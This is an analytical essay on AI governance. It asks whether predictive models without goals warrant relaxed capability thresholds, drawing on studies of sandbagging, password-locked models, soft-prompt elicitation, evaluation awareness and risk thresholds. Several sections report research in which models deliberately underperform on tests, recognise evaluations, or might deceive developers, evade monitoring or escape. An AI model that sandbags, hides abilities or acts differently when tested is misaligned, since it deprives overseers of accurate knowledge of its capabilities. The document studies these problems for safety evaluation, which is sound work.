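None of this requires a model that wants to improve AI, because the developer supplies that aim. A predictor could trigger the second route if its answers saved researchers enough time. Events at Anthropic in 2026 give some support to this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, after an 11-week investigation, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the previous rate since October 2025 on a combined index of benchmarks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and mainly used the models as assistants.

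Those assistants were trained heavily on tasks, so a pure predictor might not speed up research as much. But their record shows that a company can come close to the threshold, and perhaps cross it, while people still choose what to work on.

METR's estimate of the acceleration had a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it was unclear whether the pace had doubled. Anthropic's August report had estimated an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not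 crossed".

In September, the Anthropic card for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. As Zinner explains, the company based this on expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold.

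The two statements are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it "observes or expects". Acting on expectations makes sense, since benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision, so outsiders can't check them.

Crossing this threshold is supposed to lead to much stronger safeguards. Anthropic recommends that any developer who crosses it make a strong argument on three points:

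- No group of users, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.
- Malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, gain no significant help in causing one.
- Nobody has trained dangerous goals into the model, on purpose or by accident, or the model is for some other reason unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

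Proof that a model had no goals would largely settle the last point but wouldn't address the other two. These are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. It does commit to delaying development if it has a highly capable model, clearly leads its competitors, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

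### Loss of control

Of today's capability thresholds, Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings refers most directly to goals. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". These systems must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the chance of a later global catastrophe.

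A condition in brackets says the system need only be able to commit the sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". A system can therefore meet this threshold without having such a goal, as long as somebody could give it one. A predictor that only answers questions and has no access to anything else would fall below the threshold, but it could reach it if a company put it in a loop that writes and runs the code for training new models.

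Once a system is over the threshold, its propensities become part of the argument that it is safe. Anthropic expects this argument to rely at first on a lack of capability, and later to rely on some mixture of monitoring, restricted access, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows this pattern. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that harm from misalignment, known or unknown, is unlikely. It separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Showing that a model lacked goals would greatly strengthen the argument about misalignment, but the claim about deliberate engineering would still need its own evidence, because someone could add a goal later.

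The EU Code more clearly separates a model's capabilities, propensities, and affordances, listing them under different headings as sources of systemic risk, much like the three pillars in "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks". The propensities include pursuing goals and resisting attempts to change them. They also include making things up and performing unreliably, which a model without goals can do too.

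Signatories must define their risk tiers by capability and may add propensities. A company with a goalless predictor could therefore consider the model's lack of goals when estimating risk, but it couldn't define its tiers by that alone.

Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels concern whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company can't rule out its undermining human control. The levels are defined by capability, although the danger they address comes from a model's goals. A predictive model might reach them by skillfully writing a stealthy character, even if it had no goal of its own that stealth would serve.

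### Compute and revenue

These distinctions matter in law only if a model's training used enough computation. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the model's parameters times the tokens in its training data. A predictor with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It would fall under the EU presumption but not SB 53, whether or not it had goals.

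A company can challenge the European presumption by arguing that its model's particular characteristics make it an exception that does not pose systemic risk. The developer of a goalless predictor might try this and would have a good argument about loss of control, but it would still have to address the risks of weapons, cyberattack and manipulation.

Size is a poor guide to the danger from specialised design models. Training a genome model with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, well below both limits. The model might also be too specialised to count as general-purpose in Europe, although the EU can designate smaller general-purpose models individually.

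Revenue is even less related to what a model can do. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties, including publishing a framework, only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A small laboratory that trained an equally capable predictor would have fewer duties, although its users could do just as much harm.

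## How should a model without goals be tested?

Capability thresholds only work if tests reveal what a model can do. A model with goals may deliberately score below its ability because a low score helps it achieve them. Even without goals, a model may score below its ability because it is imitating someone who would score badly.

A model that wanted to avoid extra safeguards could deliberately answer wrongly when a developer tests its knowledge of viruses. Researchers call this sandbagging. A pure predictor has no motive to do this, but if the questions look like a school worksheet, the most probable continuation is a pupil's answer, including the pupil's mistakes. Codex similarly wrote worse code after buggy examples.

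*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary is not.

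To find out what a predictor can do, evaluators have to search for the inputs that bring out its best performance. Even the format of a test can hide ability. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* that benchmarks especially penalise base models, which may contain the answer but fail to give it in the required format.

### Searching with soft prompts

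In 2024 porby (Ross Nordby) proposed a way to automate this search, which he describes in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025). A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers before processing it. An ordinary prompt can use only the lists that belong to real tokens. A soft prompt is a sequence of lists that can contain any numbers, so it can specify a task more precisely than words can.

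To train a soft prompt, an evaluator inserts it into the model's input and measures the loss on examples of the desired behaviour. A training program then adjusts the soft prompt, but not the model, to lower the loss, and repeats the process many times.

The length of the soft prompt measures how much conditioning a capability needs. porby defines the conditional distance as

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T.

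Here n is the number of tokens in the soft prompt, L is the loss of model M on data D with a trained prompt of that length, and T is the loss threshold for success. If one token is enough, the behaviour is easy to elicit from the model. If no length is enough, prompts alone probably can't produce it.

porby tested this on small base models. These are the losses for one with 160 million parameters (lower is better).

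| Task | No soft prompt | 1 token | 4 tokens | 16 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a single token | 23.5 | 0.18 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding a path across a grid | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Predicting chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predicting ordinary text | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

If success at repetition means a loss of 0.001 or less, the conditional distance is between two and four tokens. Chess needed much more conditioning. At 1,024 tokens, the loss had reached 0.91 and was still falling slightly, but the model struggled to produce legal moves. porby suspects that the soft prompt mostly improved surface features such as the format of the moves. Soft prompts didn't help with ordinary text, as one would expect of a model already trained to predict it.

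He also used soft prompts to turn a chat model, TinyLlama, back into a plain predictor. Without a soft prompt, its loss on ordinary text was 0.0245 higher than its base model's. When both models had 64-token soft prompts, the gap was 0.0087, nearly two-thirds smaller. The chat model still tended to write dialogue, but its assistant character complied far more readily with questionable requests.

porby's definition of goal agnosticism leaves open how easily someone could prompt a model into simulating a dangerous agent. In the forum post that announced the method, *Soft prompts for evaluation*, he says that he wanted to measure this. A long distance to a deceptive agent that resists correction would mean that users were unlikely to produce one by accident.

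The experiments don't yet show that the method works on powerful models. porby used a single graphics card and couldn't finish training most of the prompts, which may be why 64 tokens did worse than 16 on the grid task. He warns that failing to elicit a behaviour doesn't guarantee its absence. The method can also overstate what a model can do, because a long soft prompt contains hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers and might teach the model something new, much as the French dictionary would.

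### How well does elicitation recover hidden ability?

To check an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the strong model's ability without using the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers could judge answers but had no good examples, reinforcement learning still often worked. Fine-tuning on examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, made the locked models better than Llama 7B but didn't restore their full ability. This could be a serious problem for testing a predictor that exceeds human experts, because nobody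 could write a good enough example.

Greenblatt and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that hide their abilities, but password-locked models are more like predictors. These locked models have no motive to fail, and do badly only because they have learned to imitate a weaker author when a certain cue is missing.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of them to sandbag, or perform below their ability, and another team tried to identify those two. At first the second team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three of the others. It classified two correctly once it could also train the models.

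Training on a single correct example from the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It also sometimes improved the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Evaluators of a predictor can largely ignore this difficulty, because they need to know what the model can do, not why it did badly before. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to unlock than password-locked ones.

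No elicitation method works best on every model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several on a base Mistral model and an instruction-tuned one. On password-locked versions, putting five examples in the prompt gave accuracies of 58 per cent for the base model and 51 per cent for the instruction-tuned one, while full fine-tuning averaged only 28 and 18 per cent. On versions altered by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, fine-tuning did better, with 58 and 29 per cent against 27 and 28 for the five examples.

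Adding random noise to the models' weights recovered little or nothing in either case. But *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that noise consistently improved models that had been prompted to underperform. Evaluators should therefore try several methods and use the best score, which is still only a lower limit on what the model can do.

### Do current models recognise tests?

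A model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately fail it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experimental OpenAI training run in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Apollo and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested 2 per cent of the time early in the run and 20.6 per cent late in the run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so safety training can't explain the rise.

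OpenAI has since reported that this kind of reasoning increased during similar training of o3 and newer models, and that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger rise at Anthropic, from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Li and colleagues also showed 12 models a set of 746 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best.

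A model can recognise a test without acting differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 per cent between conditions. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* describes another in which 3 to 6 per cent of responses mentioned a possible test, and refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common among those responses. Even at the top of both ranges, that difference would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point.

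Refusing more often is also different from hiding an ability. Most direct evidence of sandbagging comes from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke it. The noise injection paper mentions one in which leading models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, underperformed even though the researchers had given them no goal. So current models can recognise tests and underperform on them, but these studies don't show that any model has hidden a dangerous capability from its developer in an ordinary evaluation.

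A pure predictor may also recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of the Olmo 3 base models already differed between test questions and real conversations, and that the difference was larger after fine-tuning. The base models almost never mentioned a test. The difference may partly reflect style, since benchmark questions are written differently from ordinary chats.

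A predictor could perform below its ability on a safety test even if it has no stake in the result. If its training data contain many stories about AI systems that hide their abilities from testers, a prompt that looks like a safety test of an AI might lead it to predict a poor answer from such a system. It would then be imitating sandbagging. Evaluators could try to avoid this by presenting the same question as part of an expert's published work.

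### Whose prompts should evaluators use?

Propensity tests measure how often a model behaves dangerously, and for a predictor the answer depends heavily on the prompts. The overall rate is

Σ P(x) r(x),

where P(x) is how often the prompt x comes up and r(x) is how often the model gives a dangerous response to it. Training determines r(x), but P(x) depends on who uses the model.

Suppose random strings of text practically never produce a dangerous response, ordinary users' prompts do so once in 100,000 times, and a skilled attacker's prompts do so half the time. If the model gets 10 million requests a day, including 1,000 from attackers, it will give about 600 dangerous responses a day, 500 of them to attackers. An evaluator who sampled only ordinary prompts would predict only about 100. If the number of attackers' requests doubled, the total would rise to about 1,100, even though the model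 hadn't changed.

An agent with a stable goal would tend to pursue it across many different prompts, even though its behaviour varies with its inputs. A predictor has no stable goal, so a single propensity score is a poor summary of its behaviour. Evaluators should report how often it produces harmful output for ordinary users and, separately, for attackers.

Soft prompts could help estimate how often attackers would succeed. porby argues that if large soft prompts can't make a model misbehave, people typing into a chat window will find it very hard to do so. That would be reassuring about a model kept on a company's own computers, but less so about one with published weights, which anyone can retrain.

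### Can clean tests prove that a model has no goals?

porby's sampling clause requires that a random sample of a model's behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimiser. Suppose evaluators agree on how to draw the samples, and n independent samples turn up no dangerous optimiser. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

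n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Three thousand clean samples give a bound of about one in a thousand, and three million give about one in a million. A developer could generate three million short samples, but would also need a reliable way to check them all. Even a failure rate of one in a million could be too high, since a model handling 10 million requests a day would then fail about ten times a day.

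porby's standard in the *FAQ*, the chance of guessing a text from its hash, is far stricter. A SHA-256 hash has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values, so a blind guess has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching a given one. Someone who had checked a billion samples a second since the Big Bang would have about 4 × 10²⁶ clean samples, and a bound of about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. No amount of sampling could establish the property porby describes.

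The calculation also assumes that failures are as likely in testing as in use. A model that became dangerous only after receiving a particular password would pass millions of random tests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a similar concern about checking a deceptive model only occasionally. The model might recognise the checks, or take the chance that nobody would check the one output it needed to cause a catastrophe.

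Tests are more useful for disproving goal agnosticism than for proving it. In the *FAQ*, porby says that small experiments can't prove that future language models will be goal agnostic, but that evidence against it would change his mind considerably.

porby's experiment with ordinary text is one such test. If a model had a goal that its input didn't imply, pursuing that goal would distort some of the model's predictions. A soft prompt trained on ordinary prediction might correct the distortion and lower the loss, but in his small models it made almost no difference. But the test could easily miss a rare distortion. A distortion that added 10 to the loss on one token in a billion would raise the average loss by only 0.00000001.

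### Evidence from inside the model and from its training

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes several kinds of internal structure that could predict well in training, including a plain predictor, an agent that makes some predictions worse so that later ones will be easier, and an agent that predicts well only to gain power later. According to the paper, interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is probably the only way to learn how a model turns its knowledge of the world into predictions.

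Interpretability could in principle cover inputs that nobody has tried. Finding the same objective influencing a model's output on recipes, court records and computer code would be strong evidence against goal agnosticism. If researchers understood the whole model and found no such objective, that would be much better evidence for goal agnosticism than a sample of outputs with no sign of an objective.

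Current tools are not good enough for this. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, detectors trained to find deception in a model's internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but also wrongly flagged honest models with harmless habits, such as using double negatives. Heidari and colleagues found that their internal signal for a test correlated only weakly with whether a model's response showed awareness of being tested (below 0.19 in every model).

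Arguments about training could also cover inputs that testers haven't tried. In the *FAQ*, porby imagines a predictor trained on both chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affected the predictor's output in ordinary chess, its training loss would rise, and training would weaken the preference in that game. The model would learn to apply each preference only in the right game. As developers add more games, authors and kinds of data, fewer preferences could apply everywhere without making some prediction worse.

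*Conditioning Predictive Models* also argues that training may favour a deceptive agent if its goal is much simpler to specify than the one developers intended. Human preferences are complicated, so training a model to satisfy them might produce such an agent. Predicting the next token is a simple goal for a model that already understands the world, so a deceptive agent has less of an advantage.

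But a predictor also has to represent how its data were collected and apply this to new situations. A deceptive agent could work that out whenever it needed to, so its internal design might still be simpler than the predictor's. The paper suggests making data collection as straightforward as possible to reduce this advantage, but doesn't claim that this would be enough.

These arguments can make hidden goals seem unlikely, but they are much less certain than porby's standard requires. He is about 90 per cent confident that reality will be closer to his expectations than to an imagined critic's on a set of questions that includes whether current systems are goal agnostic. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument from training is wrong, and that one sample in a million would then be dangerous. The chance that a random sample is dangerous would be at least one in 10 million, about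 10⁷⁰ times the chance of guessing the hash.

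## Does the absence of goals weaken the case for capability thresholds?

Suppose a developer has good evidence that its predictor has no goals, though not enough to meet porby's standard, and asks a regulator for lighter rules. Cohen and Hutter would support a limited version of this request, because they think regulators may treat imitation learners differently from long-term planners. A more general argument has four premises.

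1. Capability thresholds guard against models that people misuse and models that are misaligned.
2. A model without goals cannot be misaligned.
3. For such a model, part of the thresholds' purpose therefore lapses.
4. If the thresholds apply unchanged anyway, developers have no reason to choose the safer design.

The conclusion is that regulators should relax capability thresholds for models without goals, either by raising them or by requiring weaker safeguards above them.

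### Do the premises hold?

Most thresholds guard against misuse, misalignment or both, but those for automated AI research are an exception. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to express the leading companies' thresholds in common units. They treated automated research separately because it has no single path to harm. It could worsen several other dangers, including concentration of power, which doesn't require an AI with goals.

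A model without goals also cannot itself be misaligned, but a character it simulates can be, and so can an agent that someone builds around it. The premise that the model has no goals is therefore useful only to the extent that the developer controls what people do with the model.

How much of the thresholds' purpose lapses depends on the route to harm. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempted attacks in a year (N) by the chance that each succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). They do this for the world with the model and the world without it, and the difference is the harm the model adds:

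added harm = (N × P × h with the model) − (N × P × h without it).

Suppose extortionists attack hospitals' computers 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for an annual total of $100 million. With a new model's help, they attack 1,500 times a year and 3 per cent succeed, so the total rises to $225 million and the model has added $125 million. This calculation doesn't depend on the model's goals. If the model might also launch attacks by itself, the expected cost of those attacks would be counted separately, and removing the model's goals would remove only that cost.

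How the developer releases the model can matter much more. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that is 1 for a model anyone can use on the company's computers, less than 1 for a model restricted to approved users, and possibly more than 1 for a model with published weights. With factors of 0.2 and 3, the model in the example would add $25 million a year in harm if the developer restricted it and $375 million if it published the weights. These numbers are invented, and Anterola and colleagues call their own figures for cyberattacks illustrative. They found too little evidence to calculate a limit for biological weapons.

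The premise about incentives describes current law fairly well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the heavier legal duties depend on computing power, capability or the size of the developer. Building a model without goals therefore doesn't exempt a developer from them. It does help the developer argue that the model is unlikely to commit sabotage, an argument Anthropic makes about its own models in its risk reports, but this is a small benefit compared with the money companies can make from agents.

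### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give a different reason to doubt thresholds. They argue that the danger of a model's output depends mostly on where and how someone uses it. A phishing email, for example, might tell an employee that a project is due today and ask her to open an attachment. The email is ordinary except for the harmful attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about biology in general.

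Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as software that scans emails and blocks dangerous web addresses. They also criticise policymakers for seeking a level of training compute at which models become dangerous, and settling almost arbitrarily on 10^26 operations. They think testers should assume that people can misuse any model, and try to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare.

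If they are right, a predictor's failure to refuse matters less than it seems, because even a model trained to refuse harmful requests can't recognise many of them. But their argument also counts against relaxing thresholds for models without goals. The absence of goals is a property of the model, so it can't show that the model will be safe wherever people use it. Somebody would also still have to measure capabilities to give defenders early warning.

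Part of their argument is now out of date. They wrote that information about making pathogens was readily available on the internet and that everything else, including the laboratory work, was the hard part. Novices have since done far better on virology questions with models than with the internet alone, although the 2025 laboratory trial partly supports the point about laboratory work.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. For example, leaving dangerous biology out of the training data has to happen at the model level.

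### Comparing a model with what people already have

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a model with published weights by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing technology. An analyst first describes the threat, the existing risk and the defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

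A capability threshold can be too strict by the standard of marginal risk if it covers an ability that people can already get elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues gave automated searches for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. That judgement dates from early 2024, and OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra as Critical in 2026 suggests it needs revisiting.

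Kapoor and colleagues gave fake sexual images of real people as their example of considerable marginal risk. Nobody thinks image generators have goals, but people without any special skill can use them to make such images of a particular person, and many of the models run on an ordinary phone or laptop. Marginal risk can therefore justify light rules for one ability and strict rules for another, regardless of the model's goals. Kapoor and colleagues also leave out AI takeover scenarios, where a lack of goals would help most.

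The choice of baseline is another problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers compare their models against different baselines. If a company may include models it expects competitors to release, each company can justify a reckless release by assuming that the others will be reckless too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm a model could cause later, partly because people can fine-tune it. A predictor might add little to existing sources of information but a great deal to the supply of capable agents once someone has turned it into an agent.

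### Limiting risk instead of capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses setting limits on risk directly. A risk threshold specifies the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flying.

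This kind of limit would reward a developer for removing a model's goals. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and a model's risk is 0.6 in 10,000 from misuse and 0.9 in 10,000 from its own goals. The total of 1.5 in 10,000 is over the limit, but an equally capable model without goals would pass. Both models would fall on the same side of a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies seem to set capability thresholds by asking whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, without considering how likely that is, and that this can make the thresholds too strict.

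Even so, Koessler and colleagues don't recommend replacing capability thresholds with risk thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

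Claims about goals would be especially prone to this bias, since a developer could cut its estimate of the risk of loss of control almost to zero by asserting that its model has no goals, which no test can establish. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate different parts of a risk. For a predictor, one group could estimate the chance that it has goals, and another the chance that somebody will build it into an agent.

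Another drawback of a single limit on total risk is that it allows a reduction in one risk to be offset by an increase in another. American rules for rocket launches once limited the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. To simplify licensing, they now set one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A rocket that releases little toxic gas can therefore scatter more debris and still comply. Likewise, the developer of the goalless model could release it more widely until the risk from misuse rose from 0.6 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the public would lose much of the benefit of the safer design. Separate limits for misuse and loss of control would prevent this.

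### Can regulators use measurements of propensity?

To estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, regulators need to know its propensities as well as its capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes this point, but says the science of measuring both is at an early stage.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure propensities. More capability usually makes a model more likely to succeed at a task, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, a very cautious model may decline to answer questions it could have got right, while a reckless one guesses. The method therefore estimates the range of a propensity within which the model is likely to succeed. The researchers tested it on six families of language models after shifting the models' propensities in either direction. Measurements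 from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone.

These results support using propensities in risk estimates, but they don't yet help the developer of a goalless model. According to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), the earlier study covered only a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to give opinions on subjects one doesn't understand. None of these measures whether a model has goals. The researchers were also able to shift the models' propensities, and a predictor's behaviour is likely to depend even more on its input.

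*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) expects propensities to matter more as models become capable of more kinds of harm. But it warns against inferring how an agent will behave in real use from a model's answers to a questionnaire. This warning applies especially to a predictor, which might answer as whatever character the questions suggest.

### Reasons to keep the thresholds or tighten them

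Even a perfect measurement would describe the model only as it was when tested. Kapoor and colleagues emphasise that users can fine-tune away the alignment of a model with published weights. The absence of goals may be even easier to undo, because users can run the model in a loop that pursues a goal without any further training.

The law may not cover whoever turns a predictor into an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that laws aimed at large developers can miss highly capable agents built by smaller companies. If a regulator relaxed the rules for a large company's predictor and a small company made it into an agent, it might be that neither company has to test the agent. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the law should focus on the parts of a system that produce and constrain its actions, such as the loop, the tools it may use and the access controls. This would put the heavier duties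 on whoever supplies those parts, though a regulator would still have to find out who that was.

In some ways, thresholds matter more for a model without goals. Since a predictor has no reason to refuse, its developer has to rely on other safeguards, and needs a threshold to decide when to add them. A developer that has avoided building agents also needs to test what its predictor could do if someone turned it into an agent. If the lack of goals reassures the developer enough to release the model more widely, more people could misuse it or turn it into an agent, which could cancel most of the reduction in risk. In the invented example with four routes to harm, wider release raised the total risk from 3.95 per cent to 7.3 per cent, close to the original 7.8.

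These points are good reasons to test a goalless predictor for dangerous capabilities at least as thoroughly as an agent. They don't make the predictor more dangerous overall than an agent with the same abilities, because an agent could also be misused, its refusals are often easy to remove, and it might do harm on its own.

### Which thresholds should change?

Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons should stay where they are, because they concern what a person could do with the model's help. A predictor may need stronger safeguards above the threshold, because it doesn't refuse harmful requests.

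The thresholds for cyberattack and manipulation should also stay when a person directs the model. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattack depends on how much expected harm a model adds, while OpenAI's depend on what a model can do. In theory, a developer could get credit under Google DeepMind's threshold for anything that made harm less likely. But that threshold concerns the help a model gives to attackers, who don't need the model to have goals. To assess attacks without human supervision, the developer should test the predictor with the software and tools that would let it act.

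The absence of goals does weaken the case for thresholds on sabotage and escape, provided that the developer has good evidence that the model has no goals and can keep it that way. The developer has less need to watch for the model deceiving staff or copying itself to other computers if the model has no reason to do either. The full requirements should return if the developer runs the model in an agent loop or trains it to complete tasks. Protection against theft should stay even if the model has no goals, because a thief could misuse the model or convert it into one that pursues goals.

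The right safeguards for automated AI research depend on who directs the work. If researchers ask a predictor questions and choose the experiments themselves, the main dangers come from their choices and how fast they can carry them out. If software lets the model choose and run experiments, the whole system is an agent, and concerns about sabotage also apply.

In both cases the research may produce a new model that does have goals, so the predictor's lack of goals offers little reassurance. The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose depends on whether AI progress has sped up, and would apply regardless of who directed the work. A regulator could keep this kind of threshold and vary the safeguards according to how much the researchers decide for themselves.

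Koessler and colleagues see thresholds for training compute only as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look. A model's lack of goals doesn't weaken the case for using them this way, because a regulator can apply the filter before anyone has studied whether the model has goals.

### When could a regulator give credit?

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes somewhat lighter regulation for models that aren't agents. It sorts AI systems by how many of three characteristics they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A general predictor with expert-level ability but little autonomy has two. Its developer would have to register it before training, and national authorities would have to approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm was below a set level. If the model were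 also autonomous, the authorities would have to approve a safety plan before training and certify a mathematical proof that people could control it. A developer who avoided autonomy would therefore face much lighter requirements, but would still have to show that the risk of misuse was low.

The proposal has two weaknesses when applied to goalless models. First, it would put a highly capable but narrow model, such as one that designs genomes, in a lower tier that requires only a qualitative safety audit, even if the model could help someone design a dangerous virus. Second, it defines autonomy as the ability to carry out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight. A user could give a predictor that ability with ordinary scaffolding, so its tier could change after the authorities approved it.

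A regulator could also encourage the safer design by making agents more expensive to build. *Keep The Future Human*, a set of proposals for AI policy, would impose strict liability on developers of highly autonomous, general AI, making them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This would give developers a reason to choose a predictor, and the regulator would not have to relax any tests for misuse.

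If a regulator did want to relax some requirements for a model without goals, it could reasonably do so under these conditions:

- The credit applies only to safeguards against the model's own sabotage or escape, and the regulator sets a separate limit for misuse.
- The developer shows outside assessors how it trained the model, including that it never rewarded the model for the consequences of its outputs, and the assessors find no sign of goals in their own tests.
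- The developer tests what the model can do with good prompts, further training and scaffolding, and bases the safeguards on the best result.
- The developer keeps the weights private and secure, and can detect and stop users who turn the model into an agent without permission.
- The credit ends if the developer trains the model further, connects it to new tools or opens it to more users, until the assessors have checked it again.

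A company that ran a predictor on its own computers for approved drug researchers might meet these conditions. The regulator could then excuse it from some of the monitoring meant to catch a model deceiving its developers, but still require tests for weapons capabilities, checks on users and protection against theft. If the company later let the model order chemicals and run experiments by itself, it would have to meet the full requirements for an agent.
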